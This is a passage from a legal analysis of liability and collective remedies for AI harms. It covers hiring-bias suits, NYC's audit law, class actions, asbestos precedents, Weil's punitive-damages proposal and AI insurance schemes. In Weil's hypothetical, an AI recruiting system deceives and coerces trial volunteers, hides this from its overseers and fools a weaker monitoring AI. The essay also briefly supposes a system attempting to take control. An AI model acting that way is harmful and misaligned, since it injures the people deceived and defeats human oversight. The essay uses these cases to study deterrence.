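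Private plaintiffs may soon be bringing most of these cases. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the litigation, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted, and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted few or no new federal disparate-impact cases, and more state and private ones.

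### New York City's Local Law 144

A city could avoid some of these problems of proof by making employers measure the disparity themselves, as New York City has done since it began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or choose staff for promotion must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, and notes that the audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. An employer could therefore comply without learning whether its tool has a disparate impact by age, the subject of the collective action in *Mobley*.

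The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and it relied mainly on complaints. The New York state comptroller examined its record from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one case of non-compliance when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

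Better call routing would have solved only part of the problem. Applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Applicants to employers that ignore the law are the least likely to know, because those employers also fail to send the notice that might have prompted a complaint.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices. Researchers cited by Consumer Reports checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024 and had results for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because many may have decided that it did not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it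 more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion.

The researchers in the Consumer Reports article suspected a further reason. Most of the published audits showed no bias above the EEOC's threshold, although other research suggested that many hiring tools would fail. An employer with a bad result has to choose between publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court and risking a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could cost at most about $550,000, and only if somebody noticed it, while a discrimination suit could cost a large employer much more.

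Even an honest audit can miss bias if it combines results that should be analyzed separately. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women for the first job, and the reverse for the second. Both sexes have an overall selection rate of 30%, so the combined ratio is 1, indicating parity, but the ratio within each job is 0.5. Sellers reports research at Stanford University that found a similar problem in AI hiring tools.

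The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to improve its handling of complaints. It also promised interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Those would help more than a better telephone line for complaints, because an inspector who watches a tool at work can find problems that no applicant has noticed.

### What a US class action requires

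The classes that the *Mobley* plaintiffs want would be much larger than the age collective. In a class action for damages, everyone who fits the class definition is a member unless they opt out. Someone who has never heard of the case can receive money from it, and can also lose the right to sue separately.

Because a judgment binds these absent members, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the plaintiffs to show that the case is suitable for a class action. The class must be too large for all its members to join the suit individually, and the members must share at least one important question that has a common answer. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the rest, and they and their lawyers must represent the other members adequately, which means having no serious conflict of interest with them. In *Mobley*, a common question would be whether Workday's scoring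 tool disadvantages Black applicants. A Black applicant whom the tool scored would have a typical claim, but someone who applied only to employers that had switched the tool off would not.

A class that seeks damages must also show that the common questions predominate over the individual ones and that a class action is better than the other ways of resolving the dispute. The conditions for an injunction are looser. The defendant must have acted in a way that applies to the class generally, so that one order can help all its members. Members of such a class usually have no right to opt out.

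Algorithms can make the common question easier to establish. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who said the company had discriminated in pay and promotion. Thousands of managers had discretion over those decisions, and the Court saw no "glue" holding their reasons together. If a single program had made the decisions, lawyers could have tested it. Tenants have made a similar argument about RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. They say the software replaced many separate pricing decisions with one unlawful scheme. The landlords reply they were free to ignore its recommendations, much as Workday says employers make the final choice.

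Other AI systems make it harder for courts to handle claims as a group. If a bank replaces a printed leaflet with a chatbot, the advice may differ from one customer to the next, and even for the same customer from one day to the next. A court would then have to read the conversations one by one to find out whom the bank had misled.

The underlying law can reduce this difficulty by prohibiting an act that occurs before people's experiences diverge. A Massachusetts statute bars employers from making applicants take a lie detector test. In *Baker v. CVS*, an applicant to the pharmacy chain argued that an AI analysis of his video interview was such a test. On that theory, CVS had wronged everyone who took the interview, and a court would not need to decide whether the AI judged anyone correctly or whom CVS would otherwise have hired.

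Class actions also solve the problem of cost. If an expert's analysis of an algorithm costs $500,000 and each applicant has lost $5,000, nobody can sensibly sue alone. If 10,000 applicants sue together, each pays $50 for the analysis. With the invented model, the residents' $3 shares of the yearly risk would together be more than enough to pay for experts. A class action would therefore remove the financial obstacle to suing, but the residents would still need a claim.

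### Representative actions in the EU

The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets an organisation sue in place of a named plaintiff. Only "qualified entities" approved by a member state, typically consumer associations, can sue under it. To bring cases in another member state, an entity must be non-profit, independent and solvent, and must have worked publicly on behalf of consumers for at least a year. The defendant must be a trader that has breached one of the EU laws listed in the directive's first annex, in a way that harms or may harm the collective interests of consumers. That list now includes the AI Act.

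To get an injunction, the entity does not need any consumer's permission, and it does not have to prove that anybody suffered a loss or that the trader was careless. To get compensation, it must describe the consumers who would benefit, and they must have a chance to accept or decline representation. Each member state decides whether consumers have to opt in or may opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in.

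A consumer association could thus ask a court to stop a breach of the AI Act before it has injured anyone, which no rejected borrower or job applicant can do under the rights described so far. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale threats to public health and safety. A developer that skipped this work might be harming the collective interests of consumers in the directive's sense. However, the developer would have a strong defence, because the Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce these rules. A court would have to decide whether that leaves any room for a private injunction. The association could also enforce only the duties in the Act, so it could not ask a judge to ban a properly assessed model for being too dangerous.

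The directive also leaves out everyone who is not a consumer. Transformative Private Law lists workers scored by an employer, students ranked by a university and welfare recipients flagged for fraud by an automated system. They may suffer in the same way and in the same numbers as consumers. The GDPR lets non-profit bodies represent people outside the marketplace, but those people can be compensated only if they are identified and, on the post's reading, have given instructions. A member of an inferred group may be neither a consumer nor identifiable.

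Courts have been fairly generous about who may sue. In 2022 the CJEU allowed consumer associations to sue Meta over GDPR breaches without instructions from any user, if national law permits it. A Dutch foundation, The Privacy Collective, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of all Dutch internet users whose data they had processed. It could show support partly by counting "likes" on a web page. The post recommends building on this with opt-out actions, simple online expressions of support, and categories of claimants so that courts need not value each person's loss separately.

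These procedural reforms would help people who have rights but no practical way to use them, but they would not create rights where the law gives none. For example, if a company profiles a group using data that it cannot link to any individual, the GDPR does not apply to that data.

### Future victims in the asbestos cases

Asbestos tested whether a class action can deal with people who have not been hurt yet. Breathing the fibres can cause lung cancer or mesothelioma, another deadly cancer, but often decades later. By the early 1990s, lawyers and companies knew that many thousands of workers would fall ill, though not which ones. Two groups of defendants tried to use class actions to settle with these people in advance, but the Supreme Court rejected both settlements.

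Twenty former asbestos manufacturers and a group of plaintiffs' lawyers negotiated the settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) before the suit began, then filed the complaint, answer and settlement on the same day in 1993. The class consisted of everyone who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos through their own or a family member's work and had not yet sued, which may have included millions of people. The settlement set a range of payments for each disease, with no adjustment for inflation, and limited how many claims the companies would pay each year. People with no symptoms would receive nothing until they became ill, and by then nearly all of them would have lost the right to go to court.

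The Supreme Court found that the class members had too little in common. They had been exposed to different asbestos products, in different ways and for different lengths of time. Some had cancer, some were healthy, and some smoked. Their interests also conflicted. People who were already ill wanted large payments at once, while healthy people needed a fund that would keep up with inflation and still have money decades later. The same representatives had bargained for both groups. The judges also doubted that any notice could reach "legions so unselfconscious and amorphous". Someone who did not know that she had breathed asbestos, or who had no symptoms, could hardly make an informed decision about opting out.

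The settlement in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) did not let class members opt out. Fibreboard, an asbestos manufacturer, relied on a rule that allows a mandatory class when a limited fund is too small to pay everyone, because otherwise the first people to sue would take all the money. The settlement was worth $1.535 billion, almost all of it from insurers. Fibreboard would have paid only $500,000 of its own money and kept a business worth up to about $235 million.

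The judges objected that the parties had agreed on the size of the fund without proving how much money was available and how much the claims were worth. A company with limited funds was also supposed to hand over all of them. The settlement left out tens of thousands of people who had already sued, many of whom got better terms. Future claimants, some of them not yet born, had no separate representatives to bargain against those who were already ill.

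Some of these objections would have less force against a class of people facing a catastrophic AI risk. Residents exposed to the invented model all face the same danger from the same product, with the same probability. If they asked for an injunction to withdraw the model, there would be no fund to divide, and whether the developer had been careless would be a question common to all of them. They might disagree about whether they wanted the model withdrawn, since many would be using it, but the differences that defeated the asbestos classes would mostly be absent. However, the residents lack an advantage that the asbestos workers had. Asbestos had already made other people ill, so experts could estimate from experience how many of the workers would develop each disease.

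The residents should also be glad of the two rulings, because a developer might one day want a settlement of its own. On the figures used earlier, ten years of risk from the invented model has an expected cost of about

10 × 1/10,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

A developer might offer that sum in return for the release of all future claims, and an economist could call the price fair. If the disaster then happened, one million bereaved families would each receive $10,000 from the $10 billion, a thousandth of their loss, while the developer kept its remaining assets. *Amchem* and *Ortiz* make it very hard for a company to obtain such a release from people who do not know they are giving up their claims.

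In 1994 Congress created a way to represent future asbestos victims. A bankrupt company with asbestos liabilities can set up a trust for present and future claims, and the bankruptcy court appoints a representative who can bargain for people who are not yet ill without knowing their names. But the law covers only asbestos, and only companies already sued over asbestos injuries. A similar law for AI might divide a bankrupt developer's assets after a disaster whose effects took years to appear, but it would not give anyone a reason to appoint a representative before the disaster.

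### Can a group have a claim that its members lack?

In the asbestos cases, each future victim would at least gain a claim when they became ill. But some AI harms could cause a clear loss to a group even though no single member can show one.

Suppose a biased hiring tool selects 210 out of 1,000 older applicants for interviews, and experts agree that an unbiased one would have selected 240. Thirty people lost an interview because of the bias, but nobody can tell which of the 790 rejected applicants they were. Building a fair tool and running the applications again would not identify them, because two equally fair tools can choose different people. Each rejected applicant who sues alone has less than a 4% chance of being one of the 30, far below the usual standard of more likely than not.

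The law professor David Rosenberg proposed a solution for cases about toxic chemicals, which raise the same difficulty when they cause some but not all of the cancers in a town. The defendant would pay for the total harm, and everyone who might have been harmed would share the money in proportion to the probability that the defendant harmed them. If each lost interview was worth $10,000, the employer would pay $300,000, and each of the 790 would receive about $380. This would give the employer the right deterrent, but no one would be fully compensated, and 760 people would get money for a loss they had not suffered. Judges have been reluctant to adopt this approach without legislation.

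A model trained on a great many books raises a different problem. The model might work just as well without any one author's book, but it might be too poor to sell if every book by a minor author were removed. Each author, if asked to show what the developer gained from her book, would then have to say that it gained nothing, even though the authors together made its profit possible.

American courts have no general doctrine that would let a class win when no individual claimant can be identified. Rule 23, which governs federal class actions, cannot enlarge anyone's substantive rights because the Rules Enabling Act forbids procedural rules from doing so. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), every class member also needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court. A class action can make a claim affordable and supply better evidence for it, but the claim itself must come from other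 law.

A legislature could let a group recover where its members now cannot, either by adopting Rosenberg's proportional damages for discriminatory algorithms or by defining the wrong as using a forbidden system on someone, as in the lie detector case. Neither change would cover the invented model in an ordinary year. Proportional damages divide up a harm that somebody has suffered, even if nobody knows who, and in such a year the model has harmed no one. The second change would not apply because the developer does not use its model on the residents in the way that CVS allegedly used a lie detector on applicants.

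To give the residents a claim, the statute would have to make exposure to the risk itself grounds for a lawsuit, perhaps by entitling each resident to $3 for every year in which a developer ran a model above a stated level of danger. A class action would then be easy to organise, since every member would have the same claim for the same amount. It would be harder to prove the level of danger and, in a federal court, to persuade the judge that a risk worth $3 was an injury.

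## Damages as a deterrent to catastrophic risk

A developer that expects to pay damages for the harm its models cause has a financial reason to make them safer before anyone is hurt. This incentive requires only that the developer believe someone will have a claim later. It could therefore reduce risks that have no claimant yet, provided that the developer could pay for the harm if it occurred.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability addresses the main problem with frontier AI, that developers profit from their models while other people bear much of the risk. Governments could instead tax the risk, as many tax carbon dioxide emissions. A tax suits those emissions because every tonne does about the same damage, and no flood victim could trace a flood to one driver's car. Weil thinks AI is the opposite case, because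 a model's danger is hard to measure in advance but an injury can often be traced to a particular system and its developer.

### How much care is enough

Negligence law has a well-known formula for how much care a person owes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board, and Judge Learned Hand considered whether its owner should have kept an attendant there. Hand reasoned that people owe a precaution if

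B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Juries usually hear only that the defendant had to take reasonable care, but the formula expresses the economic idea behind that phrase.

For the invented model described earlier, the expected loss (P × L) is $1 billion a year, from a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion loss. A filter that halved the probability would reduce the expected loss by $500 million a year. Under Hand's formula, the developer would be negligent for omitting the filter if it cost $200 million a year, but not if it cost $700 million.

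A plaintiff suing for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution, such as a filter, that the developer failed to take. Gabriel Weil compares this to a car accident in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Courts consider whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth making or a lighter car would have been enough. A plaintiff is similarly unlikely to win by arguing that a developer should not have built its model at all. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, there may be no reasonable precaution for the plaintiff to name. Negligence law can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company's records of its own risk research might later help a plaintiff prove carelessness.

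Strict liability avoids these problems because the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Weil believes that courts could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous without departing much from existing law, but does not expect them to do so by default. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add activities to this category and usually do not apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. Products liability is easier to invoke if a court accepts that the model is a product. But a claim that a product's design is defective often depends on whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence.

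### When liability works worse than regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell concluded that regulation has the advantage over liability when companies could not pay for all the harm they might do, or might escape being sued for it, perhaps because victims cannot trace the cause. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and it tends to cost less to administer because courts get involved only after harm occurs.

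Catastrophic AI risk meets both of Shavell's conditions for preferring regulation. A developer could not pay for a million deaths, and if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. But developers probably know more about their models than any regulator does. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should supplement regulation and fill the gap until it arrives. One of their reasons is a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. The threat of damages restrains only companies that recognise the danger.

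Weil replies that regulators need to know more than juries do. To write a good rule, regulators have to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong and work out what developers should do about it. A jury only has to put a price on the risk, after seeing how the system failed. Strict liability also rewards a developer for inventing a new safety measure, while a developer that only has to follow rules has little reason to do more than they require. This reply is fairly convincing for accidents that developers can pay for. For larger ones, Weil agrees that existing tort law falls short.

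### Harm beyond a company's means

A developer has less reason to prevent a disaster that would leave it judgment-proof (unable to pay what it owed). Suppose the invented model's developer is strictly liable and can pay $200 million a year for the filter that halves the yearly risk. The table shows what the filter is worth to developers of different sizes, ignoring insurance.

| What the developer can pay | Expected damages per year without the filter | Yearly saving from the filter |
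|---|---|---|
| The full $10 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $5 million |

Only a developer that could pay damages in full would buy the filter. A negligence rule would change little. Under that rule, the $1 trillion developer might avoid all liability by installing the filter, but that would save it only $100 million a year, half of what the filter costs.

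Damages give a developer no incentive to make a disaster less severe if even the milder disaster would bankrupt it. For example, an emergency shutdown system that cut the death toll from one million to 200,000 would reduce the loss from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, saving $800 million a year on average. But either loss would bankrupt the $1 trillion developer, so damages give it no reason to pay for the system. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a disaster that kills a million people.

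Courts may also award less than the full loss. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such liability unfair or socially undesirable. Weil says in the AXRP interview that wrongful death damages in almost every US state leave out what life was worth to the person who died. Relatives recover for their own losses, such as lost income and care. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, a court that read the law literally would award nothing, because no relatives would be left. Weil does not expect courts to reason this way but suggests changing the wrongful death statutes.

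### Weil's punitive damages

In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil writes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He proposes collecting damages for those disasters in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. If an AI system injures someone in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages based on the expected cost of that catastrophe.

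Weil's main example is an AI system that recruits volunteers for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. It also fools a weaker AI system whose job is to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to

100 × $100,000 = $10 million.

The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of an uninsurable catastrophe, with an average loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is

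0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

and dividing it among the 100 plaintiffs gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages. The developer therefore pays $2.01 billion instead of $10 million. Weil's justification is that the developer was lucky. A system willing to deceive people might have waited for a chance to do more damage, and the people who released it could not have been confident that it would reveal its faults in such a limited way.

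The calculation becomes more complicated when a system injures people in several ways. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the punitive award for one plaintiff as

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm. In the drug trial, this share is 1/100, and the last fraction is 1 because all the injuries are alike.

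EP is an elasticity that measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries that the developer could pay damages for.

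Suppose the system had also injured 100 patients by misreading handwritten doses, and this too cost $10 million. Teaching it to read handwriting would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so these injuries might have an elasticity of 0.2, against 1 for the deception. The average would be 0.6. The two groups would then receive

$2 billion × 1/2 × 1/0.6 = about $1.67 billion for the deceived participants, and

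$2 billion × 1/2 × 0.2/0.6 = about $0.33 billion for the other patients.

Without the elasticity term, each group would get $1 billion. Weil expects companies to try hardest to avoid the cases with the largest awards, and wants the largest awards to be in cases whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Preventing small accidents without preventing large ones

A developer might respond to these awards by eliminating the small accidents without reducing the large risk. It could, for example, train the recruiting system not to lie to patients without making it any less willing to deceive its overseers. The formula discourages this to some extent. If the developer prevented only half the injuries in the drug trial and the catastrophic risk stayed the same, the 50 remaining plaintiffs would receive $40 million each and the developer would still pay $2 billion. But if it prevented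 all 100 injuries, it would pay nothing, even with the same catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this possibility in the AXRP interview.

Weil's scheme also depends on small accidents being reasonably likely. In the drug trial example, an award of $2 billion is enough only if the injuries were certain when the developer released the system. If they had a 10% chance of happening, that award would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it created, so the award would have to be $20 billion. If the chance was 0.1%, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which the developer probably could not pay. The formula makes this correction if CT means the harm that the developer should have expected. But Weil's post also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would make the award too small.

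Weil replies that developers do not need to see many of these cases, or even any, because those who expect large awards after a near miss may be careful enough to avoid one. Weil thinks even a very capable system might have near misses, since it could try to take control and fail, or care so much about a narrow goal that it did not mind getting caught. But Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the scheme would not work for disasters that are unlikely to come with a warning.

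Someone must therefore still suffer an injury before a court can award damages under the scheme. The participants in the drug trial are identifiable claimants, and the punitive damages make their cases much more valuable. The residents who live with the risk from the invented model could not sue for these damages in a year when the model injured nobody. Whether they could ask a court to stop the risk is a question of standing and injunctions. If a student used the model's instructions and infected only a classmate, the classmate could sue, and the award might reflect the danger to everyone else.

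### How a jury would estimate the odds

A jury might have great difficulty telling a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% risk, yet the difference would change the award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil suggests using tests of the model to estimate N. For each way a catastrophe might happen, experts would estimate whether the model could cause it, how likely the model was to do so if it could, and how much harm would follow. Multiplying the three figures for each scenario and adding up the results would give a lower bound, because the experts would not have thought of every scenario.

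The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at release. By trial, everyone will know that the system failed and that no catastrophe followed, but neither fact should directly affect the estimate. The way the system failed may still show what the developer should have known.

Weil argues that juries need not be accurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. This condition is hard to meet when estimates differ by large factors. If the true risk were 0.2%, half of all juries might estimate it at 0.02% and the other half at 2%. Each group is wrong by a factor of ten, but the average estimate is 1.01%, so developers would expect to pay about five times the correct amount.

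Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects court estimates to be improvised and highly variable, and doubts that developers could learn from them what to fix. Companies might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk involves estimating its size, even if nobody states the number. A legislature could also give juries a formula with inputs that are easier to measure. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed one that would increase punitive damages based on how many items on a checklist of dangerous features applied to the case.

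### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

US law would currently prevent an award like the one in Weil's example. Plaintiffs must normally prove malice or recklessness to receive punitive damages, and even ordinary negligence may be hard to prove against an AI developer. The Constitution's Due Process Clause also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million against an insurance company that also owed $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards would be constitutional if the punitive damages were ten or more times the compensation.

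In Weil's example, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1. At a ratio of 9 to 1, each participant in the drug trial would receive $900,000 in punitive damages. The total would be $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion risk.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is at least as serious an obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages from a tobacco company after her lawyer told the jury to think about other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. The jury may consider the danger to those people only in judging how reprehensible the conduct was.

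Courts can sometimes take account of harm that did not happen. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But the Court explained in *Philip Morris* that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff. In Weil's example, nearly all of the potential harm would be to people outside the lawsuit. If the $2 billion risk fell equally on 330 million people, each participant's share would be about $6.

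Weil responds that punitive damages exist mainly to add deterrence where compensation alone would deter too little, and that this purpose does not require malice. The law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell made a related argument decades ago without persuading the courts. In the AXRP interview, Weil says not to expect judges to adopt this proposal either. A statute would have a better chance. It could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and it could also warn developers in advance, which would meet the constitutional concern about fair notice.

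But notice would not resolve the Court's worry in *Philip Morris* that a jury would have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly they had suffered. Guessing would be even harder for a disaster that never happened.

### Compulsory insurance

The listing for a talk Weil gave at Harvard in February 2026 describes a framework that combines punitive damages with strict liability and mandatory liability insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models (Harvard College, 2026). A developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before releasing it. This would address the winner's curse, because even a developer that thought its model was harmless would have to pay a premium set by a more cautious insurer. It would also replace an uncertain future cost with one the developer had to pay now.

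The insurance market can cover only a small part of the risk. Weil says policies tend to max out at around $10 billion, enough to pay for 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Weil would initially set the boundary between ordinary and punitive damages at about this level, and raise it for any developer that bought more coverage.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an older model for compulsory insurance, requires US nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of protection: ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The paper recommends a similar structure for AI because private insurers might otherwise withdraw from the market suddenly. It also notes that the nuclear scheme has earned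 the government a modest profit.

Trout (2024) proposes a version for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Trout would cap the developer's liability well above what it could pay itself and require it to insure up to that cap. Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators. With no record of past AI disasters to set prices by, they would have to study how one might happen and inspect the developers. Nuclear insurers already send engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry's own safety institute once told a power company's board that managers had ignored warnings, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

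Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, as a model for AI. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators can require them to do it, so the government takes on a risk that is already small, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Weil therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, and thinks the Act's approach makes sense only if the purpose of liability is compensation.

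Trout answers that bankruptcy limits every company's liability anyway. Raising the limit far above a figure such as $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. Weil could accept this result, since doing less is the right response when a model's risks exceed its benefits. In the invented disaster, private layers as large as those in the nuclear scheme would cover about $13.5 billion of a $10 trillion loss, or roughly 0.1%. A developer's incentive would disappear at the top of those layers, just as it does at bankruptcy, unless the government also charged for the risk it took on.

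### The state as insurer

Trout proposes such a charge in a paper on uninsurable risks. Any developer training a model above a set level of computing power would have to buy government cover for disasters, at a price based on the risk. The old federal fees for covering nuclear plants were based on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more safely. Trout wants AI fees to reward greater care. If the fee for the hypothetical model equalled its full expected loss, the developer would owe $1 billion a year. Buying the $200 million filter would reduce the fee by $500 million, so even a developer with few assets would have a reason to buy it.

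Unlike Weil's punitive damages, this fee would be payable before anyone was injured. It could even cover human extinction, although neither the government nor the developer could pay afterwards. However, somebody would have to estimate the risk in advance, which Weil considers the main weakness of taxing AI.

Trout would get the estimates by regularly surveying experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for an answer that is more common than the group predicted. If the group predicted that 10% would choose "1 in 1,000" but 25% did, everyone who chose it would get a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they believe that most others will too.

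Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees low, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. A deeper problem is that the method pays experts for agreeing with one another more than expected, not for being right, so it would not correct them if they all underestimated the same danger.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) raises a political objection to public insurance. Governments support vaccine makers and nuclear operators partly because the public benefits from vaccines and energy. It is less clear why taxpayers should take on the risks of a private AI company.

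Competition could also overwhelm any charge that a government could realistically collect. The finance researcher David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to build an AI system that can do everything a human mind can. A catastrophe would harm both of them, whichever one caused it, so its cost does not affect the choice between going first and letting the rival go first. For example, suppose that success is worth $2 trillion to the winner, that releasing the system costs $0.1 trillion, and that there is a 10% chance of a disaster costing each company $50 trillion. Going first is worth

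0.9 × $2 trillion − $0.1 trillion − 0.1 × $50 trillion = −$3.3 trillion.

If a company lets its rival go first, its expected loss is 0.1 × $50 trillion = $5 trillion. Each company therefore prefers to go first, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Tan suggests making developers deposit money before release, which they would lose if they released a system without an independent safety certificate. A debt that falls due only after human extinction would not deter anyone, because nobody would be left to collect it. The ideal deposit would be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one company, or $100 trillion in this example. Tan admits that no one could post such a sum for a global disaster, but calculates that smaller deposits would still help. In the model, the loser of the race gets almost nothing, and a less extreme race would be easier to slow down.

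### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation without adopting anything like Weil's punitive damages. Its revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove. The old directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at no less than €70 million, and the new one removes that option.

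This last change could matter after a disaster with many victims. But the directive provides only compensation, and only to people who have suffered harm such as death, injury, property damage or lost data. In most member states, a company can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might use this defence if its model failed in a way that no researcher had anticipated.

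The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's or user's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Tran sees both directives as a response to the disadvantages that victims of AI face in proving their cases. The withdrawn directive would not have changed the position of people whom AI had not yet harmed.

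In the United States, Weil says in the AXRP interview, legislatures that reform tort law almost always make it harder to sue. Several recent federal proposals on AI would do the opposite:

- The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would create a federal right to sue over AI systems, which individuals and state attorneys general could both use, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for a claim.
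- The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that it would override some state AI rules but let states protect people more strongly than the federal law does.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.
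- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It appeared on 7 October 2026, the same day as a separate Senate framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

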